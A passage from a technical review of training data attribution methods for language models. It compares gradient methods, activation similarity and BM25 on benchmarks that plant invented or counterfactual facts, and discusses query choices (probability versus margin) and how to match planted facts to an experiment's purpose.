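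The queries come from examples held out of training. In the one query that Jiao and colleagues print, a model trained on false statements like the one about the cheese generates the claim that Pietro Ferrero died in Canada. If the other queries are similar, the proponents are other cases of the same swap and don't state the fact in the query, so the test measures how well a method traces a tendency to output "Canada" for "Italy". That is relevant to misinformation, which can affect a model's output about other subjects. It is less relevant to tracing a single claim about Hendrix, and BM25 can't use the subject's name, its most useful clue.

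The table gives Recall@50. LESS is a gradient method that rescales gradients in the way the training optimizer does.

| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.305 | 0.236 | 0.313 |
| Similarity of internal activity | 0.376 | 0.552 | 0.625 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.466 | 0.465 | 0.226 |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 0.493 | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| LESS | 0.500 | 0.573 | 0.491 |

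In Jiao and colleagues' tests, LESS and gradient cosine similarity beat BM25 on every model, but the gradient dot product falls below BM25 on the largest one. On that model, comparing internal activity, which they count as a baseline, does as well as the best gradient method. These results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that attribution methods consistently outperform the baselines. How the methods compare also depends on the score, since BM25 and LESS have almost the same MRR on Pythia (0.771 and 0.772).

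Small differences in the table mean little. The researchers used only queries that a model answered with the planted falsehood in all five runs. Pythia gave the false answer to 9.1% of the roughly 275 held-out examples, so its scores rest on at most about 25 queries. Llama-3.1-8B gave it to 43.6%, so the columns also cover different queries. Even a perfect method would score below 1, because each query would have about 62 proponents if the swaps were spread evenly over the 20 answers, and only 50 fit in the top 50.

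Gradient cosine similarity and similarity of internal activity tied on Llama-3.1-8B, but retraining separated them. Jiao and colleagues deleted the ten highest-ranked examples for each swapped answer and trained the model again. It still gave the false answer 20.2% of the time when they ranked examples by similarity of internal activity, 1.0% when they used gradient cosine similarity, and 27.3% when they used BM25. The paper gives no figure for deleting random examples, so retraining alone may explain part of each drop, but it can't explain the gap between 20.2% and 1.0%.

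Methods with equal recall can evidently find different documents. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared rankings across 35 fine-tuned models, some trained on DATE-LM's altered facts. Methods based on gradients, internal activity and shared words agreed little.

### Invented functions and rules in CATT

CATT, the benchmark Yu and colleagues built, consists entirely of fictitious knowledge. They added new words to the vocabulary of Qwen3.5-4B and used them as names for functions, each of which always returns the same new value. A language model wrote documents of about 140 words for each function, including tutorials, test files and cheat sheets. Each function had between 1 and 50 documents. None of the documents contains the phrase "the output of", which begins every query.

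One version adds a one-line distractor for every document. The distractor copies the query's format and gives the right value but names a different function. A separate task teaches sorting rules, such as sending a suitcase to the Birch queue if it has a red strap and to the Cedar queue otherwise. The query then asks about a "valise", a word that does not appear in the training documents.

BM25 found every proponent for the functions and the rules, and 96% when distractors were added. Most gradient methods did badly. EK-FAC, which approximates H in some detail, had an average recall of 0.59 on the functions, 0.06 with distractors and 0.19 on the rules. The recall of TRAK, another gradient method, fell from 0.88 to 0.07 on the functions as the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50.

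BM25 succeeds partly because of the choice of fact. A made-up function name is a perfect search term because it occurs only in the documents about that function. "Haskett" would be one too. The distractors copy the wording of the query and its answer but never include the function's name, so they don't remove this advantage. For Haskett, the experimenter could write distractors that name him and mention his home town or his concerts, but not his instrument. Some of the planted documents could also call him by a nickname, much as FTRACE-Synth gives each entity several names.

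Teaching so much invented material also damaged the models. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, accuracy fell from 49.5% to 31.5% in a model trained on the functions and to 19.7% in one also trained on distractors.

### Why the gradient methods failed

The failure in CATT is another form of saturation. During training, the model learns a previously unknown fact well. By the time the tracing method runs, the model predicts the value in each planted document with near certainty, so the token that matters most has almost no gradient.

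Yu and colleagues left the training as it was and changed only the loss used for tracing, from cross-entropy to negative log-odds:

L_odds = −ln [p / (1 − p)] = −z_correct + ln Σ_{j ≠ correct} exp(z_j)

Its derivative is −1 for the correct token's score and p_i / (1 − p) for every other token i. Multiplying these by 1 − p gives −(1 − p) and p_i, which are the derivatives of the cross-entropy loss. Therefore

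∇L = (1 − p) ∇L_odds

For any one token, the cross-entropy and log-odds gradients point in the same direction, but the cross-entropy gradient is smaller when the model predicts the token confidently. Suppose that in a planted document the model gives the function's value a probability of 0.99 and an unimportant word 0.30. Cross-entropy multiplies their log-odds gradients by 0.01 and 0.70, so the unimportant word's weight relative to the value is 70 times what it would be under log-odds.

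The researchers also tried scoring each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens instead of by the average over all its tokens. Here is the average recall for the simple gradient dot product.

| Scoring | Functions | With distractors | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, all tokens | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Cross-entropy, top 10 tokens | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Log-odds, all tokens | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
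| Log-odds, top 10 tokens | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| BM25, for comparison | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Changing the loss was enough for the functions without distractors. It was not enough once distractors were added, because averaging over all tokens favours short documents, and a distractor has about 12 tokens compared with 240 for a planted document. Counting only the top ten tokens removed that bias. On the rules, BM25 still scored far higher than even EK-FAC, which reached 0.55 with both changes. One reason may be that every rule has the same two possible answers, Birch and Cedar, so the answer does little to identify which rule a document teaches.

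The new loss also helped on real facts. In the FTRACE-TREx retraining test, accuracy fell by 40 points instead of 8 with TRAK, and by 44 instead of 30 with EK-FAC.

This saturation can bias a comparison between Hendrix and Haskett. Contradicting facts usually take longer to learn, so after equal training the model might give "violin" a probability of 0.90 in the Hendrix documents and 0.99 in the Haskett ones. The cross-entropy factor is then ten times as large for Hendrix, and his documents may be easier to trace only because the model has learned them less well. To avoid this bias, the experimenter can train both facts to the same probability or use log-odds.

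### Probability or margin

For Haskett, the obvious query is the probability of "violin". If the answer is a single token, the probability, its logarithm and the log-odds all give the same ranking, because their gradients point in the same direction.

A counterfactual fact allows another query, the *margin* of the new object over the old one:

margin = ln p_new − ln p_old = z_new − z_old

The margin is positive when the model scores "violin" higher than "guitar". Its gradient points in a different direction, because lowering the score of "guitar" increases the margin as much as raising the score of "violin". Documents about the guitar therefore matter much more.

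Here is an example with made-up numbers. Just after the injection, the model gives "violin" a probability of 0.90 and "guitar" 0.04. Training on a document changes the scores by small amounts Δz, which changes the log-probability of the new answer by approximately

Δ ln p_new = Δz_new − Σ_i p_i Δz_i

| Document | Change in violin's score | Change in guitar's score | Effect on log-probability of violin | Effect on margin |
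|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted claim that Hendrix mainly played the violin | +0.10 | 0 | +0.0100 | +0.10 |
| Article claiming that he gave up the guitar | 0 | −0.12 | +0.0048 | +0.12 |
| Biography describing his guitar playing | 0 | +0.10 | −0.0040 | −0.10 |

The planted claim has about twice the influence of the article when the query is the probability, but the article ranks first when the query is the margin. That ranking is correct, because the article does more than the planted claim to make the model prefer "violin" to "guitar", but a test that accepts only planted documents will count it as an error. The method also finds that the biography lowers the margin as much as the planted claim raises it, and the test has no label for the biography.

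Probability is a cleaner query but still imperfect. If the model had only half-learned the claim, with "violin" at 0.50 and "guitar" at 0.40, the planted claim would raise the log-probability by 0.050, and the article would raise it almost as much, by 0.048. The experimenter should therefore wait until the old object is improbable.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ranked training sentences for natural facts either by their influence on a correct statement or by the difference between that influence and their influence on an incorrect statement. For facts, the two rankings were fairly similar. That may not hold for planted contradictions, because the study's incorrect statements used answers that few documents support, such as Germany for the location of Paris. A planted claim that Hendrix played another instrument would contradict "guitar", which many documents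 support.

Subtracting one statement's BM25 score from the other's, as a margin query does, cancels the subject's name because the two statements share every word except the answer. For Hendrix, this would leave a search for documents that mention violins and not guitars. In the experiments by Sindlinger and colleagues, BM25 did much better when it used the correct statement alone. A margin query can therefore make a gradient method look better than it is by weakening the BM25 baseline.

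Probability is therefore the better query for testing whether a method can recover planted documents. The margin is suited to studying why the model prefers a falsehood to the truth, and it needs labels for the documents that state each answer. These labels are easy to obtain when the subject is invented. If the experimenter plants the guitar claim about Haskett before the violin claim, as in the test for reversion without re-teaching, they have a complete list of the documents that state either answer.

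### Matching the facts to the purpose

A method that traces invented facts perfectly may still do badly on natural ones. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia and another on a copy without the sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a tested fact. For rarer names, they removed sentences that mention either. The first model got 20.5% of 3,221 facts right, and the second still got 17.3% right. Of the roughly 660 facts the first model got right, the second got only 261 wrong.

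They then traced the facts that did depend on the removed sentences. Even with the best method, only 26% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both the subject and the object, compared with 35% for a model trained on a different collection of text. With one of the methods, about two thirds of the top sentences for the Wikipedia model mentioned only the subject or only the object.

These figures are not directly comparable with the near-perfect scores on invented entities and functions, because the models and measures differ. But they suggest that natural facts often lack the short list of source documents that fictional facts have by design. Unknown real facts resemble natural ones more closely by the earlier criteria, but their labels are incomplete for the same reason. An experimenter who uses them should retrain the model without the top-ranked documents and compare it with one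 retrained on everything.

| Purpose | Facts to plant | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Clean ground truth | Fictional facts, with several names for each subject and distractors that mention it | The invented name is a perfect search term, so BM25 may do well for a reason that wouldn't apply to natural text |
| Tracing errors and misinformation | Counterfactual facts, with true statements about the same subjects left in the training data | Documents about the old object also affect the answer, so the test may count correct results as mistakes |
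| Predicting performance on natural facts | Unknown real facts, preferably about events after the model's training data ends | The labels miss documents that taught the fact indirectly, so a method can score well without finding what the model learned from |
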